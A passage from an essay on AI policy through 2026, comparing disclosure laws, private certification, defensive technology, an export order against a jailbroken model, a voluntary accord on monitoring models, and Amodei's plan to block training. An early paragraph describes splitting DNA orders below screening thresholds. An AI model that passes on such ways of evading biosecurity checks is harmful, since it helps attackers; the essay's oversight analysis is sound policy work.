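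Ball told Wiblin that making sure nobody could ever build a dangerous open-source model would require "massive government intrusion into private life." He would accept that some malicious people will build one, and would rely on intelligence work, DNA screening and monitoring for outbreaks to stop them later. He admitted that each of these defences has gaps. If suppliers screen only DNA orders of 50 nucleotides or more, for example, a buyer can order pieces of 49 from different companies and join them.

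Like the backup systems that Short discussed, these defences work best if they fail independently. Three defences that each stop 95 per cent of attacks would let through 1 attack in 8,000 if their failures were independent, but 1 in 20 if the same attacks got past all three.

Buterin doubts that defence will be enough if AI improves very quickly. In a January 2025 essay he suggested that governments prepare a way to cut the world's large-scale computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. The biggest AI machines would need fresh permission every week from several international bodies, and the permission would cover all of the machines or none, so officials couldn't shut down their rivals' machines while keeping their own armed forces' running. But those bodies would hold power over the whole world, the kind of authority Bryan Caplan feared more than the disasters it might prevent.

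| Design | Who acts | What triggers action | What it can block | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure (SB 53) | Companies, with fines from the state | Size of company and model, a new release or a serious incident | Nothing | Companies may follow a different plan from the one they publish |
| Regulatory markets | Private regulators under state licence | Working in a regulated industry | Whatever the private regulator forbids | Companies may choose the most lenient regulator |
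| Ball's framework | Private auditors under state licence | A developer's decision to join | Certification and the legal protection it brings | Companies may gain protection for weak checks, or never join |
| Defensive technology | Donors, companies and perhaps taxpayers | A funder's judgement that a defence is missing | The harm, but not the AI | Defences may arrive late or reach too few people |

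### What Mythos changed

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had trained a model called Mythos and considered it too good at hacking for general release. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it shared the model with a group of companies, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, to find and repair flaws in important software. The Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve gathered the heads of banks to discuss the danger.

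Within weeks, some people who usually opposed regulation were asking for a light form of it. *No to Laissez-Faire on AI, Yes to a Light Touch* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, the think tank where Ball had worked, noted that some people doubted Anthropic's claims but that the companies in Glasswing and the government seemed to believe them. Others remained opposed, including Pethokoukis (2026), whose *AI needs a report card, not a Washington permission slip* argued that Mythos had changed the politics, whether or not Anthropic was exaggerating, but had not changed which policy was right. He was alarmed that an administration friendly to Silicon Valley was considering formal oversight, which might come to resemble the approval process for new drugs.

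Glasswing was close to what Buterin recommends, since it gave defenders a head start without any new law. But it began with very large companies, while the vice president, according to Pethokoukis, was worried about small-town banks, hospitals and water utilities. Leicht reports that when Anthropic tried to give more organisations access, the administration stopped it. Officials may have had good reason to fear leaks, but the decision kept a defensive tool from people who might have needed it. A private defence programme can depend on the government's goodwill even when the government doesn't pay for it.

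### The Fable 5 order

In June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards. It passed biology questions to a weaker model and was supposed to refuse to help build other powerful AI tools. Soon afterwards the Commerce Department used export controls to forbid Anthropic from supplying it to anyone who wasn't an American citizen. The only practical way to obey was to withdraw the model from everyone.

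Officials believed that users had partly "jailbroken" Fable 5, or found ways around its safeguards, and said that Anthropic wouldn't make the necessary repairs. The company denied that anyone had jailbroken it. Cowen, who disclosed that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Board, warned in The Free Press that such a move could cripple AI progress in America and elsewhere.

The order looks like the lunge that Cowen had predicted in March. Leicht thinks the administration acted because it felt left out. If he is right, a formal but limited role for the government might have prevented the order. But officials had been pressing the AI companies about security since the spring, and this informal influence evidently didn't satisfy them. A single case can't show whether a limited legal role would have satisfied them.

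An independent auditor trusted by both sides might have helped with the immediate dispute, which was largely about facts, by testing whether the safeguards worked. Leicht argues more broadly that if private evaluators are better at testing models than the National Security Agency (NSA), it becomes harder for the agency to argue that only it can do the job. But only Congress or a court, not a private certifier, could remove the government's legal power to issue the order.

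*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that the White House also pressed OpenAI to limit its next model, and that both restrictions ended within weeks after informal negotiations. It cites the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider such "presidential regulation" less open, accountable and stable than ordinary law. Ramzanali and Lenhart want a new expert agency, which most libertarians would oppose, but a libertarian can share their complaint about presidential regulation. A statute would restrain officials more than a private negotiation does if it specified what evidence could justify a block, who had to decide and how a company could appeal.

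The settlement also set an awkward precedent for open-source AI. As Leicht explains, Anthropic satisfied the government by showing how its software detected and blocked dangerous requests. Anyone who downloads an open model can train it to ignore such safeguards, so its developer could never give the same assurance.

That month Trump also signed an order that let companies voluntarily show their models to federal evaluators. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, notes that the order explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing and that the president had withdrawn a more ambitious draft. As written, the order is close to what Cowen wanted, but Leicht expects it to lead to more government control. The NSA will define which models count, and the government will see them about four weeks before release. Officials who don't like a model could slow down the tests and take longer to return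 calls, without ever issuing a ban.

### A voluntary accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The text, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes at length, commits each company to four layers of control:

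- It will monitor its models during training and use, and make sure they don't hack other systems "in unintended ways."
- An internal team will check that the monitoring works.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator will check it too.
- A committee of independent directors will receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

The promise about hacking addresses what went wrong in July, and it covers training as well as release. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't create a common auditor or choose a testing method. According to Görgen's *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (2026), no public authority will receive the reports or impose penalties either. A company could hire a lenient auditor, confine an alarming report to a board committee and still claim to be keeping its promise.

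The accord is weaker than the private certification of aeroplanes in the 1920s, when insurers refused to cover planes that failed certification. Still, six rival companies have now said publicly what a careful company should do, and a court could later use that standard to judge whether one of them had been negligent. The accord also gave the president a visible role in AI safety without any new legal power, which fits Cowen's "feeling of control." Its signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the steps into law later.

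### Amodei's power to block training

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wanted much more. In June he called for binding rules like those for cars, aeroplanes and drugs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026). In September he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies had to slow the improvement of AI so that safety work could keep up. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he set out five principles for a law. He still thought a complete pause was "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

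Under his plan, companies would have to assess the risks of a frontier model before training it, using it internally, or releasing it. Government agencies or private bodies they license would test it. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with nearly the same access as its staff, as supervisors do in banks. Companies could not use a significantly more capable model to help build its successors for the first 60 to 90 days. A federal agency would set safety requirements for each level of capability, and could block the training or use of a model that was too capable for its developer's safeguards. Hot Air, a conservative website that opposes the plan, notes that the agency wouldn't have to show that the model was about to cause harm.

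Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The comparison fits, because the rule would slow a runaway process much more than an ordinary one. Suppose a company now needs 180 days to build each new model with the help of the last. A 90-day wait would reduce its output from about one model every six months to one every nine. If AI could build each new model in 10 days, the same wait would reduce output from about 36 models a year to three or four. The rule wouldn't limit how much more capable each model was, so Amodei's plan would depend on the power to block for that.

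Amodei's plan uses the private auditors that Ball favours, but it would make audits compulsory and wouldn't protect companies from lawsuits in return. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report on the essay, companies would remain liable for harm even if they had followed every rule. States could also pass stricter laws. Amodei argued that voluntary promises weren't enough because even one company abandoning them could endanger the public.

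### Was it self-interest?

Critics accused Amodei of trying to regulate his competitors. Anthropic had just sold shares to the public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Hot Air argued that many of the outside auditors came from the same movement as Anthropic's founders and had received money from people connected with the company. The article also made unsupported insinuations about people's private lives, but its concern about the auditors' ties to Anthropic deserves an answer, because auditors should be independent of the company that helped design their job. Publishing auditors' sources of income and barring them from holding shares in AI companies would help.

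Amodei says his proposals apply entirely or mostly to frontier companies, but Hot Air quotes a critic who says that sample legislation from Anthropic's lobbyists defined a frontier model as one trained with 10^25 computing operations. Today's leading models use about 10^27, a hundred times more, and the California and New York laws set the threshold at 10^26. If the report is right, the law could cover many smaller companies that Amodei says he doesn't want to burden. A low threshold would account for better training methods, as Yudkowsky's falling limit does, but the same reasoning would eventually bring almost everyone under the law.

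Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that Amodei had written pages about controlling AI without discussing how to control the officials who would have the power to stop it. This is the strongest libertarian objection to the plan. Ball wanted private bodies in order to keep the security agencies at a distance, while Amodei would let a government agency veto research that had hurt nobody. Amodei does propose a defined procedure for blocking a model, which improves on the Fable 5 order, but it may not restrain the agency much if the agency also decides what counts as too capable.

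Anthropic's conduct offers some evidence of sincerity. It postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better, and barred new models for 14 days from helping to build their successors. Google had meanwhile released four new models since mid-October, so the delay may have put Anthropic at a disadvantage. A sceptic quoted by Hot Air suspected that Anthropic had missed its schedule and described the delay as restraint, and outsiders can't easily tell whether that is true.

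Other critics thought the plan was too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that safety experts expected the plan to miss the most dangerous advances, and that Representative Greg Casar renewed his call for a ban on AI too powerful for people to control. Mowshowitz supported the plan's broad direction but doubted that risk reports and audits would have much force. He also noted that companies that had promised evaluators the same access as employees were withholding some of it to protect trade secrets.

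Koonin's paper, which appeared in June, argues that any limit on training would be hard to enforce. Nuclear inspectors can look for uranium plants and biologists for suspicious DNA orders, but a data centre that trains an AI model looks much like one that forecasts the weather. He concludes that rules at home can make American companies more open and accountable but can't restrain development abroad. His argument is persuasive for small models trained on rented computers, but less so for the largest training runs, which are much harder to hide. Amodei also wants tighter controls on selling AI chips to China. His plan would work better if foreign companies stayed well behind, but he thinks Chinese models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind American ones.

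### How matters stood in December

None of these designs had become federal law by early December 2026. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that legislation had largely stalled under the Republicans, but that Democrats would control both houses of Congress from January. They might pass a bill, though the White House could resist it. SB 53 remained in force in California. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, but the accord still had no legal penalties.

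Ball may have changed his position the most. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, a hostile account of a lecture he gave in October, describes him as head of strategic futures at OpenAI. It says he was willing to consider limiting information about AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalising the industry, through agreements and incentives instead of direct regulation. If that is accurate, he was now open to something close to the state monopoly he had called "the ultimate dystopia" in May.

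Anthropic planned to start training its next model in January, or later if it wasn't satisfied with its progress. No federal law required it to get approval from anyone outside the company.
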